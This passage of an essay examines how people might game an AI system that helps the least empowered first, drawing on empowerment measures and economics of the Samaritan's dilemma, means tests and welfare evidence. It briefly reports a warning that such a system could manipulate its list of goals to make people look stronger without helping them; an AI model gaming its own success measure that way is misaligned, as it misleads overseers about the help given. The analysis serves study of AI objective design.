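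*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) estimates empowerment for passages of text rather than for people. Its method trains a writing assistant to complete passages that a language model can easily predict, on the reasoning that the writer has little empowerment over them and would rather spend time on important decisions. This seems sensible for a coding tool, but if a system used the same estimate to decide which of two programmers needed help, the one who wrote more boilerplate would appear to have less power.

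Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that an operator could compute from the logs of a deployed system. It compares how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. The statistic is a lower bound on how much an observer could learn about people's goals from what happens, so it is only an indirect sign of power. With eight goals, of which exactly one comes true each time, constant success gives 3 bits and success half the time gives about 0.6. The bound reaches zero at the chance rate of one success in eight. Below that rate it rises again, to about 0.2 bits for someone who never succeeds, because missing every time requires some control. Someone carefully faking a lack of power would therefore fail at random rather than every time. The operator also needs to know which goal each person was pursuing, so a person could instead lower the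 statistic by naming the wrong one.

The choice of measure matters even if nobody games it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 possible situations and a simulated person who always made the best choice. The rank correlation between channel capacity and a score that rises with goal attainment was 0.58, so for roughly one pair of situations in five, the two measures disagreed about which situation left the person weaker. If each situation belonged to a different person, the designer's choice of measure would often determine who got help first.

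### Money, skills, rights and self-report

A system could also rely on proxies, such as bank balances, certificates and legal records. Klyubin and colleagues mention money as one stand-in for having options, but consider it too specific to be a general measure. How the system converts money into power affects who can cheat easily. If each doubling of wealth adds 1 bit, Omar has to hide half his savings to look 1 bit weaker, and a millionaire has to hide half a million. If every $10,000 adds 1 bit, both have to hide $10,000, which is much easier for the millionaire.

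Omar can transfer money to his brother and get it back later, though his brother might keep it. He can hide his skills, for example by not sitting an exam, but he can't lend them to anyone. Legal rights are harder to hide than skills because they are often on record. A person may still lose little by giving one up, as Omar would with his unused lorry licence, although he would have to qualify again if he changed his mind.

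The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, as when a doctor vouches for someone's health or an audit confirms their income. Such evidence is better for proving strength than weakness. A bank statement can prove that Omar has money, but not that he has no other account.

Self-report is the easiest measure to lower, since a person only has to say something. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a definition of disempowerment designed for studying real conversations with AI assistants. A person counts as disempowered to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. In a conversation, the evidence for what people believe is largely what they write, so anyone who wanted a low score could write as if they believed something absurd. People in these conversations have no reason to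 do this, because the purpose is to study the assistants, not to allocate help. They would have a reason if a system gave priority to people with low scores. But it would be hard to do without self-report entirely, since an assistant may have no other way to learn that someone is in pain or is afraid of making phone calls.

### The list of possible goals

The Heitzig–Potham measure also depends on which goals are on the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can be misspecified or manipulated, because it may divide some goals into many more variants than others and some goals are much broader. Suppose one of Omar's eight goals is getting to the coast. If someone replaces it with nine separate beaches, he has 16 goals within reach and his measured power rises from 3 bits to 4. If the list already has the nine beaches, he can lower his measured power 1 bit by persuading whoever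 maintains the list that the beaches are interchangeable and should count as one goal, even though he can still drive to all nine.

To lower his score, Omar has to get goals that he can reach merged or deleted. Persuading people to add goals he can't reach would not help, because one of the measure's axioms is that adding an unreachable goal leaves a person's power unchanged. If everyone shares one list, merging or deleting the goals he can reach also lowers every other driver's score, so he gains only relative to people who don't drive. Drivers would therefore have a reason to lobby together.

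Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the list of goals from language models and general statistics about what people want, which would leave any one person with little influence over it. But they also suggest a variant in which the system gradually learns what each person wants and gives those goals more weight. Omar could then look weaker by pretending to want things beyond his reach. The AI system might also manipulate the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for raising people's power could choose goals that are easy to attain, making people look stronger without helping them.

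An appendix to the Heitzig–Potham paper offers an alternative with no separate list, in which every possible state of the world counts as a goal. Power then follows from a formula that works backwards from the end:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p^ζ 2^I(s′)

Here s is the present state, s′ runs over the states that could come next, and p is the chance that the person gets to s′ when aiming for it. The 1 stands for the state the person is already in. Suppose Omar can choose between two final states, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. If he always gets the one he wants, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, which gives him 1.39 bits. If he fakes a 50 per cent failure rate, it is 1 + 0.81 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.405, or 0.49 bits, so faking incompetence still lowers his measured power.

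Meaningless options now also count. If the system's model of the world records whether a lamp is on, and Omar can turn the lamp on or off, there are four final states instead of two, and he has 2.08 bits. Breaking the lamp would lower his score by 0.69 bits. Dropping the list removes one opportunity for manipulation, but the score now depends on how detailed the model of the world is. Heitzig and Potham name the level of detail as a possible source of convenient errors.

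### Power with and without the AI system's help

The Heitzig–Potham measure includes the help that the system is going to give, which makes it harder for people to look weak by throwing things away. Suppose four of Omar's eight goals require a bicycle, and he pushes the bicycle into a canal. If the system is certain to replace it by the next time step, those four goals are only delayed. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, his power is log₂(4 + 4 × 0.99²), or about 2.99 bits. His unaided power is 2 bits, because without help he can reach only the other four goals. Under the Heitzig–Potham measure, he gets a new bicycle but hardly any extra priority for other kinds of help. If the system used unaided power instead, his measured power would fall from 3 bits to 2, and his priority would rise accordingly.

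Counting expected help makes people who depend entirely on the system seem powerful. Someone who has forgotten how to file a tax return scores as well as someone who can do it alone, as long as the assistant files it promptly. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan for its own failure by including in its model of the world some chance, at every step, that it stops working temporarily or permanently. They also describe a harsher version, in which the model includes a chance that the system becomes corrupted and starts working to reduce people's power.

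This proposal is meant to prevent dependence, but it also makes a person's measured power fall further when they discard a resource. If the system assumes a 20 per cent chance that it will permanently fail before it can replace the bicycle, Omar's measured power falls to about 2.7 bits. With a 50 per cent chance it falls to 2.3, and if failure is certain it equals his unaided power of 2 bits. The higher the chance of failure the system assumes, the more Omar can gain by getting rid of his bicycle.

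Unaided power is also hard to estimate. A person who has had help every day leaves no record of how they manage alone. The assistant could switch itself off for a day to find out, but Omar could fumble on purpose that day. It also isn't obvious what "without help" should mean. Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's losses against a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Such an assistant can still get in people's way, so this baseline is different from having no assistant.

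Whether people would discard things in the hope of replacements depends on what they expect. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model each person as expecting the worst action that the system has not ruled out by a commitment, although they compute the person's power from what the system will actually do. They chose this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, not because they think it is realistic. A person that cautious would never discard a bicycle unless the system had committed to replacing it. Real people may do so after seeing a neighbour get a replacement, and the model would not predict this.

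### Giving up options to gain bargaining power

All these measures treat having more options as having more power, but Schelling argues that in bargaining, giving up options can make a person stronger. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer because it is near their business, but they want to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can make a binding bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Once the seller sees the bet, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer could instead move the business, which would lower the house's value to them to $16,000, but this would leave them no better off than paying the full price.

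The bet would lower the buyer's power under a simple count of options. In steps of $1,000, the buyer could offer 20 prices without a penalty before the bet and 16 afterwards, a loss of about 0.32 bits. A measure that accounts for other people's reactions could show a gain. Suppose the buyer has exactly $20,000 and the seller was holding out for all of it. Before the bet, the buyer could have either the house or the money, which is 1 bit. If the bet makes the seller give in, the buyer has three options, which is 1.58 bits: the house and a new roof, the house and a used car, or the money.

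The result depends on whether the system predicts the seller's reaction correctly. If it wrongly expects the seller to refuse, it will conclude that the buyer can only keep the money and so has 0 bits of power. The buyer would then get a discount from the seller and extra help from the AI system.

People can use the same tactic on the system itself. Schelling observes that a government unable to collect taxes may get foreign aid that it would be refused if it controlled its own resources. Similarly, Omar could put his savings into a trust that cannot pay for home repairs. He could no longer fix his own roof, so the assistant would have more reason to fix it for him. He would lose little as long as the assistant does the repairs.

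Omar would want the assistant to see the trust deed, because Schelling stresses that a commitment is a pointless sacrifice unless the other side knows about it. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Schelling notes that the third party to a bet can agree to release the buyer, perhaps for a modest payment. If the trustee is Omar's brother and would hand over the money whenever Omar asked, Omar is feigning weakness even though the deed is genuine. To measure Omar's power correctly, the system would have to predict what his brother would do.

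## Helpers who foresee the response

So far Omar and his neighbours have predicted what the AI system would do, but the system hasn't considered how they would respond. A system that foresaw their response could announce that it won't help anyone who makes themselves weaker. Economists have studied threats like this since the 1970s, mostly with human helpers in mind. The recurring problem is that a helper who cares about the recipient doesn't want to carry out the threat.

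### The Samaritan's dilemma

In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025), the economist James Buchanan described helpers who cannot credibly refuse help, so recipients have less reason to help themselves. The dilemma has an active and a passive form. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out Buchanan's payoffs for the active form, where each side ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

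| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives help | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

*The helper's ranking comes first, the recipient's second.*

Helping is the helper's best choice whatever the recipient does. The helper gets 4 rather than 2 if the recipient works more, and 3 rather than 1 if the recipient works less. The recipient can therefore count on help and only has to compare the two outcomes in the top row, where working less gets them 4 rather than 3. So the recipient works less and the helper gets 3, although the helper would have preferred the 4 they get when the recipient works more.

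Suppose the helper threatens to refuse help unless the recipient works more. A recipient who believed the threat would work, expecting a payoff of 3 from working and 1 from slacking. But once the recipient has slacked, the helper gets 1 from carrying out the threat and 3 from giving in. The recipient can see this in advance and ignores the threat. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best when the helper made it is no longer best when the time comes to act on it. Schmidtchen's *To Help or not to Help* treats the whole dilemma as basically a time inconsistency problem.

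A helper can't get 4 just by acting first. A helper who gives help before the recipient decides gets 3, because the recipient then slacks, and one who irrevocably refuses gets only 2, even though the recipient then works. To get 4, the helper needs a binding rule to help if the recipient works and refuse otherwise.

The passive form is closer to the situation of an AI system that looks after several people. In this form, the helper prefers to give to someone only if that person doesn't work. The assistant prefers to spend its hours on Ruth while Omar has his car, but to spend some of them on him once he has sold it. Omar effectively moves first, because the assistant looks at his circumstances before it decides.

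In the passive form, the helper does gain by acting first. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, analyzes a version in which both help and effort can take any value. Extra money matters less to recipients the more they earn, so the helper gives less to someone who works more. Recipients who move first therefore work less than the helper would like, to get a larger gift. If the helper fixes the gift first, working less can't increase it, so recipients choose the effort that is best for them given the gift, which is also the effort the helper wants.

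In the earlier example, ten people skipped an evening course worth 3 units of power because the system would have taken back 2.7 units. If the system fixed each person's help for the year in January, they would keep all 3 units, and the course would be worth the effort. But the system could then give no extra help to someone who fell ill in March. Dijkstra shows that fixing help in advance reaches the helper's best outcome only if each recipient's effort has no net effect on anyone else. That would not be true if Omar used his new qualification to do Ruth's accounts.

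Another result in economics supports the opposite order. Under Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", a selfish child will maximise the whole family's income as long as the parent hands out money afterwards. The theorem works when people care only about income. Filling from the bottom has the same effect on people who care only about power. Everyone the system helps ends with an equal share of the group's total, so each wants that total to be as large as possible. This no longer works once effort brings a burden that the system doesn't share out, as with the evening course.

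### Whether it is really a dilemma

Buchanan's helper is dissatisfied because the help has not led the recipient to work. According to ProMarket, an economics website, Buchanan assumed that charity is meant to change the recipient's behaviour and has no value in itself. A helper who was simply glad to see the recipient better off might not mind the slacking. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows that when the helper is altruistic enough, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The paper concludes that the situation is "not a dilemma at all".

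The payoff table supports this, since moving from 3, 4 to 4, 3 would make the recipient worse off. A worst-off-first AI also doesn't count slacking itself as bad, because the formula for P doesn't include effort. But the argument concerns one helper and one recipient. When ten people all skip the evening course, the outcome isn't Pareto-efficient, because all ten would be better off if everyone took it. And when Omar hides his savings, Ruth ends up worse off. Neither problem depends on the helper feeling exploited.

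### Promises, savings and insurance

*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism can leave every member of a family worse off. One reason is that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals, which makes it hard for them to enforce agreements. Another is that altruists who expect to be exploited may do something undesirable beforehand to discourage it. For instance, an assistant could use up its ten hours on whatever was available on Monday, so that it had none left when Omar turned up on Wednesday without a car. This would protect the assistant from Omar, but anyone with a real emergency on Wednesday would also get no help.

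Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, study what happens over time when one side cares about the other, as a welfare office may care about its client. The client can "free ride" on this concern by acting first and leaving the office to respond to what it can't undo. Suppose Omar has 8 units of savings to last two years. In the second year, the assistant will have 6 units of help, which it will give to the worst-off first, and Ruth will have 2 units of her own.

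| Omar spends in year one | Omar has left | Both have in year two, after help | Omar's total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

For every unit Omar spends early, he has only half a unit less later, because the assistant makes up the other half by leaving Ruth with less. He need not hide anything or intend any harm. *Altruism and Time Consistency* links this to "soft budget constraints", János Kornai's term for the position of organisations that overspend because they expect someone to cover their losses.

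Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security could reduce the problem between individuals. If Omar had to keep 4 units for the second year, Ruth would end with 6 again. This remedy has a drawback for an AI system that protects people's options, because a ban on spending the money puts some of Omar's goals out of reach in the first year, which counts as a loss of power under the Heitzig–Potham measure.

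*Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) is about poor people who could insure themselves against a possible loss but may not, because they expect charity from the rich if the loss occurs. They can spend a cash transfer from the government on other things and still rely on charity, but if the government gives them insurance instead, they are covered and nobody has to rescue them.

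An AI assistant could copy this remedy. Suppose a yearly service of Omar's boiler takes one hour, and without it the boiler has a one-in-four chance of a breakdown that takes eight hours to fix. If the assistant gives Omar an hour of help to use as he likes, he may have it plan a holiday, since he knows it will fix the boiler if it breaks down in January. Skipping the service would then add an average of two hours of repairs. If the assistant instead spends the hour servicing the boiler in October, it avoids those repairs and never has to decide whether to leave him without heating.

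### Refusing someone who is already weak

A worst-off-first AI may have no feelings to overcome, but its objective puts it in the same position as a compassionate helper. Once someone has become the weakest person, refusing to help them lowers the AI's score on that objective, even if it announced beforehand that it would refuse.

The earlier example of Ana and Ben has this structure. With inequality aversion ξ = 1, Ben could win the only training place from Ana, the weaker of the two, by giving up two of his 16 options. Suppose the system now warns him that anyone who does this will lose the place.

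| What happens | System's score P (ξ = 1) | Ben's power |
|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps his options, and Ana gets the place | 3.00 | 4 bits |
| Ben gives up two options, and the system gives in | 2.95 | 7.8 bits |
| Ben gives up two options, and the system keeps its word | 2.90 | 3.8 bits |

The system would do best if Ben believed the warning. But after he has given up the options, the system scores 2.95 by giving in and 2.90 by carrying out the warning. Ben can work this out from the formula, so the warning doesn't deter him.

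Under maximin, the system has more to lose from Ben's trick and less to gain by giving in to it. As before, the trick leaves the weakest person with 3 bits instead of 4 if the system gives in, and with very slightly less than 3 if the system keeps its word. By giving in, the system would lose a whole bit of the weakest person's power to avoid that tiny further loss.

Buchanan used the term "strategic courage" for the willingness to bear the short-term pain of refusing. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* analyses a model in which more altruistic helpers are less likely to show it. Raising ξ can have a similar effect on an AI system. Suppose Omar has reduced himself to 1 bit, Ruth has 3, and the system can give either of them 1 more. At ξ = 1, helping Omar reduces the sum inside P by 4 times as much as helping Ruth. At ξ = 3 it does so by 64 times as much,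 and at ξ = 10 by about a million times. The Heitzig–Potham system chooses partly at random, so it would still occasionally refuse Omar. These refusals would be a poor deterrent because they would become rarer the more the system's score depended on helping him.

A system that serves many people has another reason to be firm, because others may learn from what it does. A commentary from FEE, an American organisation that promotes free markets, cites Buchanan's example of a teacher returning exams. Raising one complaining student's grade is the easy choice, but it leads more students to complain. People in Heitzig and Potham's model can adapt to what the system has done, so the system could in principle predict that giving in to Omar would encourage his neighbours, and refuse him for that reason.

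The behaviour model would have to supply the prediction, and the deterrent effect would have to be large, because the loss falls now on the person whose power counts most, while the benefit comes later and the system discounts it. Schmidtchen concludes that punishment in repeated encounters doesn't solve the Samaritan's dilemma.

### What Proposition 9 does and doesn't show

A binding commitment would remove the temptation to give in. Heitzig and Potham can easily represent one by deleting the ruled-out actions from their system's options. But their main result about commitments, Proposition 9, does not support a promise to withhold help.

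The proposition concerns a system that always takes the highest-scoring action and a single, perfectly rational person. The person thinks the system might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and none of the person's goals depend on whether the system makes a commitment. According to the proposition, the system should then commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. Its behaviour stays the same, but the person can now plan around it, so no goal becomes harder to reach and some usually become easier.

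A promise like this works by informing the person, whereas a promise to withhold help would have to change what the system does, because the system would otherwise end up helping.

The proof establishes less than the proposition states, though. It shows that promising the system's usual policy is at least as good as promising nothing. For other promises, it still evaluates the person's response under the usual policy, so it doesn't rule out that another promise would be better.

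Suppose Omar's only unmet goal is to reach the coast, and he has to choose between the bus and the train before he knows what the assistant has done. The assistant can either check the bus times or buy him a train ticket. If he takes the bus, his chance of arriving is 60 per cent if the assistant checks the times and 50 per cent if it doesn't. If he takes the train, he is certain to arrive with a ticket and can't arrive without one. If Omar thinks the assistant is equally likely to do either, he takes the bus, because his average chance of arriving is 55 per cent by bus and 50 per cent by train. Since he will take the bus, the assistant's best action is to check the times, which gives him a 60 per cent chance. Promising to check them leaves that chance unchanged. But if the assistant promises to buy the ticket, Omar takes the train and is certain to arrive.

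The best promise can therefore be to do something the system would not otherwise have done. With several people, it might include refusing help. Suppose the system in the training example commits to awarding the place based on the power people had a month before the announcement. Ben can no longer win it by giving up options, so he keeps them, and Ana gets the place, which is the best outcome in the table above. Heitzig and Potham treat different histories of commitment as different states of the world, so a modeller could have Ben react to the promise.

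This promise works only against a recent loss of real power. If Omar has concealed his savings for years, the system will find him just as weak on the earlier date. The promise would also leave out someone whose house burned down last week.

### Planning for the response with a tax

A helper that can commit itself can decide in advance how much of a loss to make up, taking into account how people will respond, so it doesn't have to choose between full help and refusal. Economists have worked this out most fully for income tax. Finkelstein (2025) sets out the standard model in *Redistribution*, lecture slides for a course at MIT. In this model, the government wants to help people with low earning ability but sees only their income. It can't give everyone the same standard of living, because able people would then do better by earning less and passing as less able.

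Maximin has an exact solution in a simple version where the government taxes all income at rate t and pays everyone an equal share of the proceeds. The worst-off person earns nothing and lives on this payment, so maximin requires the largest possible payment. If average income is Z, the payment is t × Z.

If nobody changed their behaviour, the best tax rate would be 100 per cent. But people earn less, or declare less, when they keep less of it. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share people keep, 1 − t, rises by 1 per cent. Raising the tax rate by a small amount Δ has two effects on the payment:

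gain from taxing existing income: Z × Δ

loss because taxable income shrinks: t × e × Z × Δ / (1 − t)

At the best rate the two are equal. Cancelling Z and Δ leaves 1 − t = t × e, so

t = 1 / (1 + e)

The best rate is 80 per cent when e = 0.25 and about 67 per cent when e = 0.5. Assuming e is the same at every tax rate, the next table shows the payment as a percentage of what people would earn on average without any tax.

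| Tax rate | Payment if e = 0.25 | Payment if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| 67% | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| 80% | 53.5 | 35.8 |
| 90% | 50.6 | 28.5 |
| 99% | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The tax rate corresponds to the reimbursement rate. At 80 per cent, a person who earns $100 less pays $80 less in tax, so the system makes up 80 per cent of the loss. Filling from the bottom among a thousand people makes up 99.9 per cent of a loss. A government that cared only about the poorest person and foresaw how people would respond would never set a rate that high at either elasticity, because the poorest person would end up with less than under a lower rate.

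The evening course shows the same thing in terms of power. Suppose Ruth is one of the ten people but is too ill to take it. Under filling from the bottom, the other nine skip it, so Ruth gains nothing. Now suppose the system commits to withdrawing help equal to only a share t of each person's gain, and to spreading the freed help evenly over all ten. Each person who takes the course keeps 3 − 2.7t units, which is more than the 1 unit lost to effort as long as t is below about 74 per cent. Just below that rate, nine people take the course and Ruth gets almost 2 extra units of help. At 50 per cent she gets 1.35.

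### Where power differs from income

The tax formula shouldn't be used to calculate a number for an AI system. A government pays the poor with money it takes from others, but an assistant's ten hours of help don't come from Omar's or Paul's power. When Omar gets stronger, the assistant can move some of his hours to Ruth, but it can't transfer his knowledge of Portuguese to her. Someone as strong as Paul gets no help, so the assistant has no hours to move from him.

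Percentages of power are also less meaningful than percentages of income. If whoever maintains the list of goals splits every goal into two equally reachable variants, everyone gains 1 bit. A person who had 2 bits now has 3, so losing 1 bit means losing a third of their power rather than half. An elasticity calculated from these percentages would change even though nobody had behaved differently.

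Tax revenue falls equally whether people work less or declare less. With power, it matters whether people give it up or hide it, because they can still use what they hide. An elasticity based only on measured power would not distinguish between the two, and a system that relied on it could misjudge who was worst off.

No study appears to have measured such an elasticity for power. Studies of welfare programmes offer evidence on how much people hide or reduce their means, but only for particular benefits and limits on income or savings. The tax model supports the more general claim that making up nearly all of every loss can harm the people at the bottom, if people respond at all and the system can commit to a policy.

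### Fixed rules and delegation

Buchanan's remedies aimed to make refusal possible. One was an ethic of responsibility, under which individuals should help only those willing to make an effort, even when refusing the others is painful. The other remedies relied on institutions. Sescon describes two that economists commonly propose, both close to Buchanan's. A helper can publicly adopt rules that make help conditional on certain behaviour and cut it off if the recipient breaks the agreement. The helper can also delegate the decision to an agent instructed to apply such rules. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) likewise includes among Buchanan's recommendations institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes.

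Some historical evidence suggests that organisations can bind themselves in this way. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* studies an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, and argues that private organisations can adopt rules that mitigate the dilemma. This is a single case, from a city whose welfare arrangements were very different from today's.

Schmidtchen compares delegation with punishment in repeated encounters and with redesigning the encounter itself, and concludes that only delegation works. A delegate solves the problem only if it doesn't share the helper's reluctance to refuse. Nobody can wear down an AI system by pleading, but a system that maximises the worst-off person's power has the same reluctance built into its objective. To act as Buchanan's agent, it would have to follow a fixed rule even when breaking the rule would raise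 its score.

The main objection to such rules is that they deny help to people who are weak through no choice of their own. Suppose 100 people lose power, and 10 of them do so on purpose to get help. If the system's screening is right nine times out of ten, it would refuse help to 9 of those 10, but also to 9 of the 90 who had bad luck. If the threat of refusal then deterred everyone from weakening themselves on purpose, everyone the system refused would be blameless.

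Disability insurance already faces this problem. Finkelstein describes disability as an imperfect "tag", an observable sign that officials use to find people for whom working is especially hard. Some people who could work get the benefit, and some who can't work don't. In the model she presents, a less accurate tag makes the best benefit less generous, so the tag's errors also hurt people who really are disabled. Recipients with milder disabilities aren't necessarily taking advantage, either. Finkelstein cites work by Deshpande and Lockwood, who found that these recipients were worse off than non-recipients with similarly mild disabilities on measures such as the risk of eviction or foreclosure.

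A helper can sometimes avoid the choice by giving a different kind of help. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises when help substitutes for the recipient's effort rather than complements it. In his example, a farming household works four hours a day on a small plot and doesn't have quite enough to eat. If it gets more food than it lacks, it may cut its work to two hours. If it has more land and gets a tractor and training, it may work eight. But if it gets the tractor and has no extra land, it may rent the tractor out and work less. Sescon's data on Philippine households suggest that gifts mostly replace work, although they complement it among those who work the most.

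For an AI assistant, this favours teaching Omar to file his tax return over filing it for him, at least if he can learn. Teaching is less useful to someone with advanced dementia, who needs an assistant to do things they can no longer do.

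## How far people hide or reduce their means to qualify for help

Whether a worst-off-first AI needs remedies like these depends on how many people would hide or give up power to get its help. Most of the evidence comes from welfare programmes, where officials have long had to judge who is poor or ill enough to receive money. People in these programmes readily hide possessions, but there is less evidence that they get rid of them. Studies differ on how much less they work.

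### Televisions in Indonesia

Every three or four years, the Indonesian government sends interviewers to about 25 million households to ask about their homes and belongings. Officials put the answers into a secret formula that predicts how poor each household is, and the prediction determines who can get cash transfers, health insurance and other help. There are stories of families throwing a tarpaulin over the television when they see an interviewer coming.

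Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, built an experiment into Indonesia's 2015 census. Interviewers asked households in a random selection of the country's 34 provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and households in the other provinces how many rooms their home had. A second random draw decided whether interviewers asked about SIM cards or a modern toilet. None of the four answers affected the formula used to decide who qualified for aid, but households had no way of knowing this.

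The researchers measured the effect in a separate national survey, unrelated to benefits, of about 290,000 households in March 2016. About 11 per cent of households said they owned a flat-screen television. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 15 per cent, in provinces where the census had included the television question. The difference had disappeared by March 2017. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the 2016 reduction as 16 per cent, citing a 2018 version of the study.

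Sales figures obtained by Banerjee and colleagues, covering 85 to 90 per cent of the market for large flat-screen televisions, show no fall in purchases. The statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of about 4 per cent at most, while reducing ownership by 15 per cent in about six months would have required a fall of 61 per cent. The researchers calculate that at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported ownership came from misreporting to interviewers. Sales figures would miss a family that gave its television away, but the set would probably have ended up in another home nearby.

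Reported numbers of SIM cards, rooms and toilets did not change. Rooms and toilets are hard to conceal because interviewers usually walk through the house. SIM cards are easy to conceal, but denying one would have helped a household less. The researchers estimate that denying a television would have raised many owners' probability of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. People seem to have hidden televisions because doing so was easy and improved their chances the most, although Banerjee and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

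The experiment measured answers to a survey that could not affect anyone's benefits, so it probably understates how much people hide when benefits are at stake. But the effect appeared for only one of the four items. Without statistical controls for earlier differences between districts, it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several items.

The result on purchases may also depend on the formula being secret. It combines 34 features of a household, and even someone who understood it perfectly would face an implied tax of only about 15 per cent on consumption. Simpler rules can have larger effects. Banerjee and colleagues note that owners boarded up their windows when England and Scotland taxed them in the 18th and 19th centuries. They also mention that the charity GiveDirectly at first chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof. A worst-off-first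 AI that announced its rule and made up 90 per cent of every loss would give people a much stronger reason to hide or reduce their means than the Indonesian census did.

Television sales are also only indirect evidence about saving, because a family worried about an asset limit could keep less money in the bank and still buy a television.

### Cars and toilets in Mexico

Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families an average of about $30 a month if their children went to school and the family attended health checks. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, this was about 30 per cent of a typical recipient's spending. In towns and cities, applicants first described their household at a registration office. Officials then visited the homes of those who appeared to qualify.

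Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared what applicants had said with what the visitors found. Their data covered more than 100,000 applicants, about a tenth of those interviewed in 2002. The percentages below come from economist Blattman's blog post about the study, *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*.

| Possession | Owners who denied having it | Amenity | People without it who claimed to have it |
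|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Tap water | 32% |
| Satellite television | 74% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Phone | 73% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Refrigerator | 12% |

The left-hand percentages are too high to apply to all applicants. Martinelli (2009) explains in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres* that officials visited only people whose own answers made them seem eligible. Suppose 100 car owners apply and 40 of them deny having a car. If all 40 seem eligible, but only 10 of the 60 honest owners do, officials will visit 50 car owners, of whom 80 per cent lied, compared with 40 per cent of all the car owners who applied.

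Still, the lying was at least partly strategic. Martinelli and Parker found that larger potential benefits made people more likely to deny owning things they had and less likely to claim things they lacked.

They attribute the false claims to embarrassment. Most people in poor urban neighbourhoods had a toilet and running water, so anyone who admitted to having neither was admitting to being poorer than the neighbours. Home visits can catch an applicant who hides a car, but officials never visit someone who has claimed enough amenities to seem ineligible, so a person who lies in this way can lose help they need. Ruth might lose help in the same way if she tells the assistant that she is managing fine.

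Some of the wrong answers may have been honest mistakes. A reader's comment on Blattman's post suggests that people without their own toilet might have said yes because they could use a shared one. Members of the same household also disagree about what it owns. Silverio Murillo, in a guest post for a World Bank blog, describes a poverty index based on 11 household characteristics. About 10 per cent of households would count as poor only if the wife answered, and 8 per cent only if the husband did. Mistakes can't easily explain why four in five car owners in the Mexican data denied having a car, but they may account for some of the smaller percentages.

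Embarrassment also affects people who already receive help. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2026) studies recipients who don't admit in surveys that they are on a programme. Concealment was less common where more people in a recipient's local network were also on the programme, and the stigma was weaker when others were less able to see that someone was receiving help.

### Work and disability benefits

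Someone who hides a car to qualify for help still has the car, but someone who stays out of work gives up earnings and perhaps skills. Benefits can lead people to work less for two reasons. The extra money reduces their need for a wage, so they might cut their hours even if they could never lose the benefit. If earning would cost them the benefit, they have an additional reason not to work. Only the second reason involves staying weak to get help, and its strength depends on the reimbursement rate.

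In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated the two effects together for US disability insurance. Some examiners are stricter than others, so a borderline applicant's chances depend partly on who handles the file. The researchers used these differences to compare similar people with and without the benefit. About 23 per cent of applicants were borderline, and without the benefit their employment would have been 28 percentage points higher. In the paper's 2012 version, the effect ranged from zero for people with more severe impairments to 50 points for those with relatively mild ones.

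These effects are large, but they don't show that half of the people with mild impairments were pretending. Some may have been able to work only with pain or great effort, and reasonably stopped once they had another income.

Taking benefits away doesn't always bring people back to work. *Assessing the Effects of Reduced Access* (2026) examines a reform that made it harder for young disabled adults to get income support. Employment hardly rose among those with mental or behavioural problems, so their total income fell substantially. The reform had no detectable effect on crime, health or problem debts, which the researchers attribute partly to people finding work and partly to other welfare payments.

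People may also turn to disability benefits when they lose other income. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates in *Do disability benefit claims rise when other benefits are cut?* that for people affected by one welfare reform, a 1 per cent fall in income led to a 1.1 per cent rise in the number claiming disability benefits. Claims also rose among women who had to wait longer for a state pension, although the eligibility rules for disability benefits stayed the same. Some of these people may have exaggerated an illness, but others may have become ill because they were poorer, or may have already qualified but not needed the money enough to apply.

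### When people simply have more money

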